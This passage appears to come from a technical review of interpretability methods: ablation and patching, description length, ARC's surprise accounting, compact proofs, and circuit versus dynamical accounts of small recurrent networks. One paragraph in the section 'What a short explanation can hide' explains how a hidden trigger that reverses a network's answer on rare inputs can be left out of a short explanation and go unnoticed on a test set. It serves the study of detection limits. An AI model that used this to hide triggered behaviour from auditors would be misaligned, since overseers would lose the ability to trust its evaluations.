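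The match between units and motifs is looser than it appears in the table. The grouping method cuts a hierarchy of similarities at a level that Driscoll and colleagues describe as arbitrary. For the two memory lesions, they combined neighbouring groups. They also searched for fixed points again after each lesion, so the moved fixed points explain the errors only after the fact.

Their learning experiment comes closer to testing a forecast. They trained a network on some tasks, froze it, and then trained only the weights from the input that indicates a new task, MemoryAnti. If motifs are reusable, the network should learn MemoryAnti quickly when its earlier tasks contain the motifs that MemoryAnti requires. A network trained on only two earlier tasks, one that required reversing a direction and one that required remembering it, learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well as a network trained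 on all 14 other tasks. Learning was much slower when none of the earlier tasks required reversing a direction.

Whether silencing individual units reveals the motifs depends on the network's activation function. Driscoll and colleagues found clear groups of units when activity could not be negative. Networks with the tanh function, which allows negative activity, had similar groups, but these corresponded to combinations of units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tested 11 tasks for double dissociations, in which one lesion harms the first task but not the second and another lesion does the reverse. For two unrelated tasks in a network with non-negative activity, an index of dissociation was 0.59 for lesions of units and 0.73 and 0.70 for lesions of two kinds of subspace. In tanh networks, most units contributed about equally to both tasks and the separation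 appeared only in subspaces, so a researcher who silenced only units would have wrongly concluded that the tasks share one mechanism.

### Damage that the network makes up for

A lesion can also have little effect because other components compensate, as the backup heads of GPT-2 small do. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, cites the Hydra effect, in which the later layers of a language model change their behaviour to compensate for an ablated attention layer. This self-repair happens while the model processes the same input, without retraining. Hu and colleagues add that the amount of self-repair varies between inputs. An ablation score therefore reflects both the component's contribution and the rest of the network's reaction, which is one reason it is an imperfect measure of completeness.

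Perturbing a component can also make it seem more important than it is, because the perturbation disrupts the rest of the network. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a song region disrupted singing at once, while birds with permanent lesions of the region soon recovered. They attribute the immediate loss to disrupted downstream circuits. A trained network with fixed weights can't recover over days as a bird can, but a sudden change to one component may still give later components inputs they never received in training.

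A dynamical explanation can predict some of a recurrent network's recovery from a perturbation. In the two-unit network, a push that changes only the difference between the units never reaches the output and almost vanishes in one step, while an equally large push along the slow manifold fades slowly. The network recovers from the first push through the same connections that maintain the memory, without a backup unit taking over, so the recovery isn't evidence that the network has a spare copy.

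A clamp prevents this kind of recovery. Comparing a clamp with a single push, and recording the hidden state as well as the output, therefore helps distinguish a return to the usual path from compensation by other units.

### When patching and ablation disagree

Patching swaps in a component's activity from another input, as interchange interventions do. Researchers often treat patching and ablation as two ways of measuring the same thing, but Khemais shows that they measure different quantities even in a network with no self-repair. The proof assumes that components contribute independently to a score whose sign determines the answer. Component i contributes βᵢαᵢ(x), where αᵢ(x) is its activity on input x and βᵢ is its effect on the score per unit of activity. If B is the input being processed and A is the other input, then

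patching changes the score by βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)),

ablation changes it by −βᵢαᵢ(B).

The change in score from patching a component depends on how much its activity differs between inputs A and B, while the change from ablating it depends on how active it is on B. If the component affects the score at all, the two changes are equal only when it is silent on A, and the size of one doesn't limit the size of the other.

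In a two-component version of Khemais's example, each component contributes −0.5 on input B and 1 on input A, so the scores are −1 and 2 and the answers differ. Patching one component from A into B gives a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which changes the answer. Ablating it on B gives −0.5, which doesn't. Either component therefore appears to control the answer under patching, but neither appears to matter under ablation. The opposite disagreement occurs when a component contributes −2 on both inputs, because patching it changes nothing while ablating it changes the score by 2.

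The first kind of disagreement also appeared in a transformer trained to look up a key in a list and return its value. One marker meant that the key was unchanged, and another meant that the network first had to undo a fixed substitution. Patching the output of one component moved the score a median of 104 percent as far as replacing the whole input would have, and changed the answer in 85 percent of cases. After the researcher ablated the weights feeding that component, the network still answered 57 percent of the inputs with substituted keys correctly. Nearly all its other answers were those it would have given if it had taken the substituted key literally.

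The assumption of independent contributions fails when one component depends on another's output. In another network trained on the same task, ablating one attention head made the network undo a nonexistent substitution on 93 percent of inputs with plain keys. Ablating the head together with the next component in the same layer caused the opposite error, and the network treated substituted keys as plain on 98 percent of inputs. A larger ablation can therefore reverse an effect instead of strengthening it, so testing components one at a time doesn't show their combined effect.

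The disagreement comes from the value that replaces the component's output, not from the fact that ablation edits weights and patching edits activity. Khemais proves that removing a direction from one component's output gives the same result whether the edit is made to the weights or to the activity, provided the network recomputes everything downstream. In a recurrent network, the activity edit must also be repeated at every step, because a weight change is permanent.

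### Effects through an idle pathway

Patching a direction instead of a whole component can mislead in another way, because it may change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to the output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

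y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 carries the input but has no connection to the output, and unit 2 is connected to the output but is always zero. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and someone patches in activity from a run with input 5, whose hidden state is (5, 0, 5). Patching all of the activity in units 1 and 2 doesn't change the output, since unit 2 is zero in both runs.

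Now suppose the experimenter patches only the direction in which units 1 and 2 increase together. The patch raises the sum h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ at 1, so the new state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention works perfectly, although neither unit carries the input to the output in normal use. Unit 1 supplies the information, and the patch transfers it to unit 2, which can affect the output.

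Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired answer. They trained one direction in an MLP layer, which processes each position separately, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their outputs. Earlier research had found the MLP layer unimportant for this task. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 percent means the preference reverses.

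| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activity | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part consists of directions that the relevant later components don't read. For the residual stream, those components are the three heads that copy the name. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Patching directions can therefore be sound, but a successful patch isn't enough reason to accept a direction. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones.

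Other researchers dispute whether the layer should be described as containing an idle pathway. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that it can also be described as containing two parts whose effects normally cancel, but they doubt that so many layers would contain such pairs. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer an account that doesn't depend on which description is used. They prove that if an activity splits into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has an opposite effect. In the three-unit network, patching the sum of units 1 and 2 raises the output by 4, patching their difference lowers it by 4, and patching both units changes nothing.

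Distributed alignment search is usually trained to make the desired answer as likely as possible, so it favours directions with larger effects. On a movie-review task in six small language models, patching one trained direction just before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not by itself better evidence that a direction carries the variable in question.

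The same check is simple in a recurrent network, because the hidden state contains everything the network retains from the past. Swapping the whole state between two runs gives the same result as joining the first part of one input sequence to the rest of the other, so researchers can find the reference effect without any intervention. In the two-unit network, swapping the sum has this effect, as it should. But matching the reference effect isn't sufficient. In the three-unit network, patching the misleading direction has the same effect as patching all three units, because the effects of the other two directions, 4 and −4, cancel. Removing the part of the misleading direction that can't affect the output leaves only unit 2, and patching that unit does nothing.

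## How short an explanation is, and what it saves

A printout of a network's weights would pass every test described so far, but it is as long as the network and saves no work. So researchers also need a test that takes length into account.

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to correct its errors. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A more detailed explanation takes more bits to state but fewer to correct. By the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one with the smallest total.

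### Counting bits for two units

Suppose each number takes 8 bits, enough to pick one of 256 values, such as the hundredths from −1.28 to 1.27. The two-unit network has four recurrent weights, two input weights and two readout weights, so stating it takes 64 bits. The one-variable account, s' = 0.98 s + x, has two numbers, the 0.98 and the input weight of 1, so it takes 16 bits. Both give exactly the right output for every input sequence, so neither needs corrections, and the one-variable account is 48 bits shorter.

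"The network adds up its inputs" is shorter still, because it drops the 0.98 and takes only 8 bits. Suppose all the inputs are 1 and predictions have to be within 0.5 of the true output. For sequences of up to seven steps, this account needs no corrections and is the best of the three. Over a hundred steps, every output from the eighth on needs a correction, and the corrections grow to 57. At 6 bits each they come to 558 bits, which makes this account by far the worst. (Nobody would list them one by one, since the shortest way to state them all is to give the 0.98.)

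The comparison also depends on which questions the explanations must answer. The 16 bits don't cover how to read s off the hidden state, which takes two more numbers (the coefficients 1 and 1 in h₁ + h₂). They also don't cover what silencing a unit does. Each row of the table adds a question to those above it.

| Question added | One-variable account | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| What is the output for a given input sequence? | 16 bits | 64 bits |
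| What happens after someone overwrites the hidden state? | 32 bits | 64 bits |
| What if unit 2 stays silent throughout? | 40 bits | 64 bits |
| What if unit 1 stays silent throughout? | 56 bits | 64 bits |
| What if someone changes any one of the weights? | No answer | 64 bits |

Silencing unit 2 replaces the 0.98 with 0.5, and silencing unit 1 replaces both the 0.98 and the input weight. By the fourth row, the one-variable account is a list of special cases and has lost most of its advantage.

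An explanation's length also depends on the language it is written in. With a shorthand for two identical units, the four recurrent weights can be written as two numbers, and describing the full network takes 48 bits. If numbers come in steps of 1/128 instead of 1/100, the closest value to 0.98 is about 0.977. Both explanations then predict an output of 0.09 a hundred steps after an input, where the true output is 0.13, so both need corrections. Two lengths are therefore comparable only if both explanations cover the same list of questions and use the same language.

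### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use a neural network's weights to verify what it will do. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, explaining a trained network means giving a mechanistic estimate of its loss or accuracy, one deduced from the weights instead of measured on sample inputs. For a network that chooses among ten options, 10 percent is already a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, though a very crude one.

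ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how a mechanistic estimate differs from sampling. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but somebody tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, on the assumption that the untested inputs behave like the tested ones. The mechanistic estimate is only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the analysis links the untested inputs to the tested ones. If the output is always 1, the mechanistic estimate can reach 1 only with an explanation of why. The boundary between the two methods isn't sharp, and a researcher at ARC admits that the group has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

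One of ARC's two scores for such estimates is surprise accounting, which closely resembles description length:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation is the number of facts it relies on that could have been different. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems to someone who knows those facts.

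The worked example in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* is a circuit of logic gates with 8 inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations, although its gates look random. The top and bottom halves each apply 7 gates to the same 8 inputs, and a final gate combines the two results.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
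|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so knowing about the final gate reduces the surprise of each TRUE output from 1 bit to about 0.4. All the patterns together show that the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the OR gate always gives TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates saved almost nothing by itself, but the final explanation needs it, so a search that added one fact at a time and stopped when the total barely fell would have missed that explanation.

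ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For example, if only one random network in 2⁴⁰ would do as well as the trained one, training supplied about 40 bits. Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that memorises facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

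### Ten parameters, forty bits

The smallest network that ARC analyses takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and outputs the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It has 10 weights and two hidden units, whose activity can't be negative. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs.

ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right:

h₁' = max(0, −h₁ + h₂ + x)

h₂' = max(0, h₁ − h₂ − x)

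The score for the first position is h₁ − h₂, and for the second it is h₂ − h₁. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the hidden state is (3, 0) after the first input and (2, 0) after the second. The first position scores 2 and the second −2, so the network correctly picks the 3. In general, one unit ends up holding the difference between the two inputs, and which unit depends on which input was larger.

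The trained network does nearly the same thing. To estimate its accuracy, ARC looked at the second position's score minus the first's. Since each unit is either at zero or responds linearly, this difference has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive a₀ and a₁ that take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. The explanation relies on three sets of checks:

- The signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
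- In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. These checks cost 4 bits.
- The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so a₀ and a₁ should be equal. They are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, which costs 11 bits per region, or 22 in total.

The sum is 40 bits. Rescaling the units to make the weights easier to read adds nothing to it, because the rescaling works for any network of this type.

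The last check also gives the error rate. A mismatch of 1 part in 2,048 tilts the network's dividing line away from the true one by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network misclassifies the inputs between the two lines, on both sides of the origin, so the errors fill a total angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution in which all directions in the plane are equally likely. The predicted error rate is therefore about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

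A less precise explanation would not have a lower total number of bits. Checking the two regions only to 1 part in 32 would take 10 bits instead of 22, but the estimated error rate could then be as high as 1 in 200. The actual rate would then be a coincidence that adds about 12 bits, bringing the total back to about 40.

ARC considers the network fully understood because 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation in training, which probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. The argument is reasonable, but ARC did not measure the optimisation separately. At 8 bits per weight, the size of the weights would give an upper limit of 80 bits.

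The next network has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy. Checking every region separately would take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network. The analysis again led to a better hand-built version, which is 99.99 percent accurate. In deeper networks, the number of regions grows exponentially, so checking them one by one would soon take more bits than the weights. ARC has not produced an adequate estimate for a network with 432 parameters, although it worked out what several of the units compute.

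### Estimates against samples

ARC's other score is the squared error of an estimate for a given amount of computation. For the 10-parameter network, a few operations gave an error rate that would have taken tens of thousands of samples to measure.

ARC conjectures that every architecture has a mechanistic method that does at least as well as sampling in the same computing time, if the method is given an explanation not much longer than the network's parameters. ARC requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. Otherwise the conjecture would be trivially true, because the explanation could simply contain the network's average output. Because the shortest explanation that answers a single question is the answer itself, comparisons of description length should also use many questions.

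So far, the best support for the conjecture comes from untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how each layer of a feedforward network with random weights changes the distribution of activity, starting with averages and covariances and adding terms for departures from a normal distribution. In networks with 4 hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage grows with width and shrinks with depth. In networks with 8 hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. In practice, the method often takes longer than sampling because the researchers did not optimise it for real hardware.

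A network with random weights has no structure to explain, even though a list of its weights is long. Similarly, a researcher at ARC says that no short program can print a random string, yet "it's random" covers everything important about it. A measure called sophistication therefore counts only the bits that describe structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests similarly treating a trained network's weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but adds that this probably won't work exactly as stated.

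ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder than feedforward ones because they reuse the same weights at every step. It also does not expect people to be able to read the explanations, which could be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself, because only the estimation method has to use them. A good score on this test therefore shows that an explanation saves computation, but not that anybody understands the network.

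### Proofs as explanations

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the length of a mathematical proof that a network reaches a certain accuracy to score explanations of that network. The network is a small transformer with one attention head that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies, which were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. They explain that the head attends to each number about 3.4 times as strongly as to the number one below it, then copies what it attends to.

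The table lists the number of arithmetic operations that several proofs require and the accuracy they guarantee, averaged over the 151 networks. Unexplained dimensions are the free numbers a proof uses that are read from the network rather than derived from the explanation.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
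| Check the network's three pathways on simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The second proof relies on how attention averages its inputs. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from them. The third proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, so it can handle many small numbers at once by assuming the worst case.

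The last two rows show how a better explanation can improve a guarantee with the same amount of computation. A crude bound on the sum of two parts adds the worst case of each, even if the two worst cases can't occur together. Gross and colleagues knew that some parts of the network hardly vary, so they treated the average of each such part separately and bounded only the deviation from it. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

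Guarantees also tended to be tighter for networks that fit the explanation better. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending on a single direction, the size of the number. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, how closely a network fit this description accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to score any causal explanation for accuracy and simplicity together.

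Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a harsh form of ablation, because it must hold even if the unexplained parts of the network take the values that do the most damage. Small errors can then add up to make the guarantee useless. Suppose the four recurrent weights of the two-unit network are known only to within 0.01. If all four errors have the same sign, the slow eigenvalue could be anything from 0.96 to 1.00. The output a hundred steps after an input of 1, whose true value is 0.13, could therefore be anything from 0.02 to 1. If the errors are independent and evenly spread over their range, they partly cancel, and the output is between 0.07 and 0.24 in about two thirds of cases.

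ARC concludes that proofs are too strict for large networks, and prefers explanations that assume errors are unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. Its explanation of the same transformer gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But these estimates are not guaranteed, and may be wrong if the errors are connected in a way nobody has noticed.

### Splitting up the weights

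In Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, description length is something to minimise while searching for an explanation, not just a score for a finished one. Braun and colleagues observe that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long, because a single mechanism may be spread over many neurons. Their method instead splits the whole set of weights into components, and an optimiser adjusts these to meet three conditions:

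- All the components together add up to the network's actual weights.
- On any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Each component is simple, which means that it reads from and writes to as few directions as possible.

The aim is to minimise the length of the mechanisms the network uses on each input, averaged over the training data. For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, the component for this fact should add to the length only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

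The recurrent weights of the two-unit network split up neatly. With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix,

(0.50, 0.48; 0.48, 0.50) = 0.49 × (1, 1; 1, 1) + 0.01 × (1, −1; −1, 1).

The first component passes on the sum of the units and the second passes on their difference. Only the first affects the output, and it contains the same information as the 0.98 in the one-variable account. The components add up to the actual weights, so they also give the effect of silencing unit 2. Only the top left entries matter then, and they add up to 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.5. In this example, a short description of the motion also describes part of the wiring.

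Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network represented more features than it had dimensions, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered those mechanisms with small errors in all three. It takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings, so these results don't establish that it would work on large networks.

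### From hidden states to a program

In 2024, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, went as far as turning recurrent networks into short computer programs. Their automatic method had four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes on a task and keep the smallest one that gets every test answer right.
2. Rewrite its weights in simpler coordinates without changing its behaviour.
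3. Group the hidden states into clusters or points on a grid, and record which state follows which for every input.
4. Search for short formulas that reproduce this table, and write them as Python code.

The third step produces a finite-state machine, a system with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. In a network that added two binary numbers digit by digit, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. The formulas set the new digit to 1 if an odd number of the old carry and the two input digits are 1, and the new carry to 1 if at least two of them are. The method found these rules, which are ordinary addition with carrying, without any human-written code.

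The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the 62 from examples, and it failed 13 of the 32 that the method solved. The method sometimes failed because the network stored continuous quantities, for example when it had to report the most frequent number so far, and sometimes because noise had put a few wrong entries in the table. Michaud and colleagues chose the smallest network that could do each task, so their success rate doesn't carry over to networks of ordinary size.

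By the definitions used here, a finite-state machine is a dynamical explanation, because it describes how the hidden state moves between clusters without mentioning units or connections. The program is closer to a circuit, because it has separate variables and formulas that connect them. But the program's carry is a component of the network only if changing something in the hidden state can alter the carry alone. In the addition network, the four clusters form a parallelogram, so each bit has its own direction, and an experimenter could test whether a bit can be changed alone by swapping activity along its direction. In other networks that stored bits, the clusters did not form a parallelogram. For those networks, the program still describes the behaviour and the finite-state machine still describes how the hidden state moves, but neither identifies a circuit.

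Description length can help decide whether to describe a network as a state machine or as a program. One of the networks added up the last five numbers it had read. If the numbers are digits from 0 to 9, the state machine needs 100,000 states, and its transition table has a million entries. The program needs only five variables, one for each number, and a line that adds them. When a network's state consists of several separate quantities, a description with a variable for each is much shorter than a list of states. For a network with only a few states and no pattern in its transitions, the table may be as short as any formula.

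### What a short explanation can hide

The network that added the last five numbers also shows how much an explanation's length depends on the variables it uses. When Michaud and colleagues skipped the second step, the method still found a correct program, but its update rules mixed the variables together and contained constants such as 190, 472 and 480. This program gives the same answers as the shorter one and looks more complicated only because its variables are awkward combinations of the last five inputs.

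One standard reply, that the choice of language matters little in the long run, doesn't help with small networks. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed machine. Changing the machine changes this length by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Such a translator is negligible next to a file of a billion bits, but it could easily be longer than the 16 or 40 bits of the explanations above. For small networks, researchers should fix the language before they see the explanations, and check whether the ranking stays the same in another language.

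An explanation can also be short because it ignores rare cases. Suppose a hidden trigger reverses a network's answer on one input in a million, and describing the trigger takes 40 bits. An explanation that omits it needs a correction of about 20 bits each time the trigger occurs, enough to identify one input among a million. Describing the trigger therefore reduces the total length, including corrections, only if the trigger occurs more than twice, which would take more than 2 million inputs on average. On a test set of 10,000 inputs, the explanation without the trigger will almost certainly have the lower total.

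The transformer that picks the largest of four numbers is a milder case. The claim that it copies what it attends to doesn't hold reliably for roughly the seven smallest numbers. One of these is the largest of the four in only about 0.01 percent of sequences, so the exception hardly affects the guaranteed accuracy. But it matters to someone who wants to know what the network does with small numbers.

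Squared error has the same weakness. If an event has probability p, estimating p from N samples gives an average squared error of about p/N, while guessing zero gives a squared error of p². Guessing zero is therefore better whenever p is below 1/N. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring errors relative to the true probability, so that a guess of zero has an error of 100 percent. On this scale, their method had an error of under 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer than one in N, using about as much arithmetic as N samples.

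## One small network explained both ways

ARC's *AlgZoo* includes a 432-parameter network that takes ten numbers drawn from a normal distribution and has to give the position of the second-largest. It is right 95.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. ARC published the network in January 2026 with a partial circuit explanation, and readers replied with dynamical analyses of how its hidden state moves.

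It has 16 hidden units, which ARC calls neurons and numbers from 0 to 15. They start at zero and follow the rule

h' = max(0, W h + w x),

where W contains the 256 recurrent weights and w the 16 input weights. After the tenth number, a readout with 160 weights turns the hidden state into ten scores, and the highest score gives the answer. As in the network of Torre and colleagues, the rule has no constant terms, so multiplying all ten numbers by a positive factor never changes the answer.

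### Five neurons that track maxima

ARC first rescaled the neurons, as it had in the 10-parameter network, and then looked for neurons with few strong incoming connections. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. With their weights rounded to whole numbers, their rules are

h₂' = max(0, h₂ + h₄)

h₄' = max(0, x − h₂ − h₄).

Let m be the sum h₂ + h₄. At each step, neuron 2 takes the old value of m, and neuron 4 takes the amount, if any, by which the new number x exceeds it. If m is 1.2 and x is 1.5, neuron 2 becomes 1.2 and neuron 4 becomes 0.3. The new sum is max(m, x), so m is always the largest number so far, or zero if all the numbers have been negative. This part of the explanation is both a circuit and a reduced model, since it identifies two neurons and gives a rule for m that passes the state-map test apart from rounding.

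Neurons 6, 7 and 1 compare earlier numbers with the newest one:

h₆' = max(0, h₂ − x)

h₇' = max(0, h₂ + h₄ − x)

h₁' = max(0, h₂ + h₄ + h₆ − h₇ − x)

Neuron 7 measures how far the newest number falls short of the largest before it. Neuron 6 does the same but excludes the number just before the newest, because neuron 2 is one step behind m. In neuron 1, the term h₆ − h₇ corrects the maximum to exclude the number two steps before the newest.

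These leave-one-out maxima are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest becomes the maximum. ARC extended the plan by hand to a 22-neuron network, which forms all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 percent of the time.

But the ten maxima alone can't determine the position of the second-largest number. The sequences 3, 2, 1, 0 and 3, 1, 2, 0 have the same leave-one-out maxima (2, 3, 3, 3) and the same last number, but their second-largest numbers are in different positions. The hand-built network's final state must therefore also hold something that ARC's post doesn't describe.

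In the trained network, the five neurons fall further short of locating the second-largest number. At the end of a sequence, neuron 6 leaves out the ninth number and neuron 1 leaves out the eighth. If the largest number is among the first seven, as it is in 70 percent of sequences, the five neurons depend only on the largest number and the last one, so the other 11 neurons must encode the position of the second-largest.

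ARC gives three reasons why it could not go much further. Most of those 11 neurons are densely connected, so their rules don't reduce to a few terms. Most neurons of the trained network have no known counterpart in the hand-built one. And ARC did not deal with the errors from its approximations, which matter more for neurons that take input from other approximated neurons.

### A spiral and an offset

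Martin Keane, a reader of the post, made the network easier to study by setting every number except the two largest to zero. The network then got every answer right. Keane found that its hidden state follows a spiral over time, and that the readout converts the phase (the angle along the spiral) into scores for the positions. The main spiral has the same shape whichever of the two numbers comes first.

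The network also has to distinguish a sequence with the largest number in position 3 and the second-largest in position 7 from one with the two swapped. The final hidden states differ by an offset about a quarter the size of the main spiral. If h(i, j) is the final state with the largest number in position i and the second-largest in position j, Keane's formula is

h(i, j) − h(j, i) = f(i) − f(j),

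where f assigns one vector to each position. The offset lowers the score of the position with the largest number and raises that of the other. Its sign has to flip when the numbers swap places, because that just reverses the subtraction. The real finding is that the offset splits into one term per position, so ten vectors replace a separate offset for each of the 45 pairs of positions.

Keane describes the spiral and the offset as sharing a low-dimensional subspace. The leading direction of f has a cosine of 0.92 with the spiral's second direction, and the second direction of f has a cosine of 0.67 with the spiral's leading direction. The angles are 23 and 48 degrees, so only the first pair is closely aligned.

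The next step deals with the nonlinearity. Each neuron is either at zero or passes on its total input, so once one knows which neurons are active at each step, the rest is linear. With D₁, D₂ and so on for matrices that keep the active neurons and set the others to zero, the state k steps after the second of the two numbers arrives is

Dₖ W … D₂ W D₁ W h = Φ h,

where h is the state just after that arrival. Keane found that the pattern of active neurons is quite stable after an input, and calculated a matrix Φ for each arrangement of the two numbers. In the table, the spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue.

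| | Largest number first | Second-largest first |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius of Φ | 0.76 to 1.05 | 1.37 to 2.91 |
| Gap to the next eigenvalue | Small | Larger |
| Variance in the scores explained | 94–98% by three directions | 87–93% by one direction |

Keane concludes that the two orders involve quite different dynamics, but the spectral radii are hard to compare because Φ covers different numbers of steps. A value of 2.91 means growth of 14 percent per step if Φ covers eight steps, and nearly a tripling if it covers one. Also, growth that multiplies all the scores by the same factor doesn't affect the answer. The last row is more informative because it describes what reaches the scores.

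### Where the accounts meet

Keane's analysis consists of forum comments with linked code, so its figures have had less scrutiny than those in a paper, but readers can check part of it against ARC's weights. Keane sorted the neurons into comparators, "wave" neurons, "bridge" neurons and three special cases (neurons 2, 4 and 9). When the largest number comes before the second-largest, the comparators that drop to zero form a different pattern for each gap between the two. When the second-largest comes first, all the comparators drop to zero once the largest arrives.

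ARC's rounded rules imply the same for the neurons they cover. The table gives the values just after the later of the two largest numbers arrives, if the largest is 2, the second-largest is 1 and the rest are 0.

| Order of arrival | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first, second-largest one step later | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest first, second-largest two steps later | 1 | 1 | 0 |
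| Largest first, second-largest three or more steps later | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second-largest first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit therefore explains part of the pattern of active neurons that the dynamical account takes as given. It also suggests how such different matrices could produce one spiral, since the states that Φ acts on differ between the two orders. The network must use other comparators to distinguish gaps of three steps or more.

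Another reader, in a comment under ARC's post, approximated the recurrent input to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 as

a(δ) × largest so far + b(δ) × second-largest so far,

where δ is the time since the largest number arrived and negative values of the second-largest count as zero. The fit explained 99.2 percent of the variance, though about 95 percent in some subsets. ARC's rules predict this form for neurons 1, 6 and 7. For neuron 6, for example, a should be 0 and b should be 1 if the largest number has only just arrived, and the reverse at any other time. The good fit for neuron 8 suggests that it belongs to the same family.

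The five neurons don't keep this information for long. Under ARC's rules, if only zeros follow, neurons 2, 6, 7 and 1 reach the value of the largest number and neuron 4 reaches zero within three steps, whatever the order and the gap were. Other neurons must encode the position before then, and the spiral presumably describes how they store it. The reader who made the linear fit had not worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position, and Keane's description of the spiral doesn't identify the connections that produce it.

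### Scores on the four tests

Most of the scores needed to compare the two accounts don't exist.

| Test | Circuit account | Dynamical account |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Not measured | Not measured |
| Longer or unfamiliar inputs | No published forecast | Built on sequences with two nonzero numbers, no forecast for others |
| Perturbation | Effects of ablation observed, not predicted | No published forecast |
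| Description length | Not counted | Not counted |

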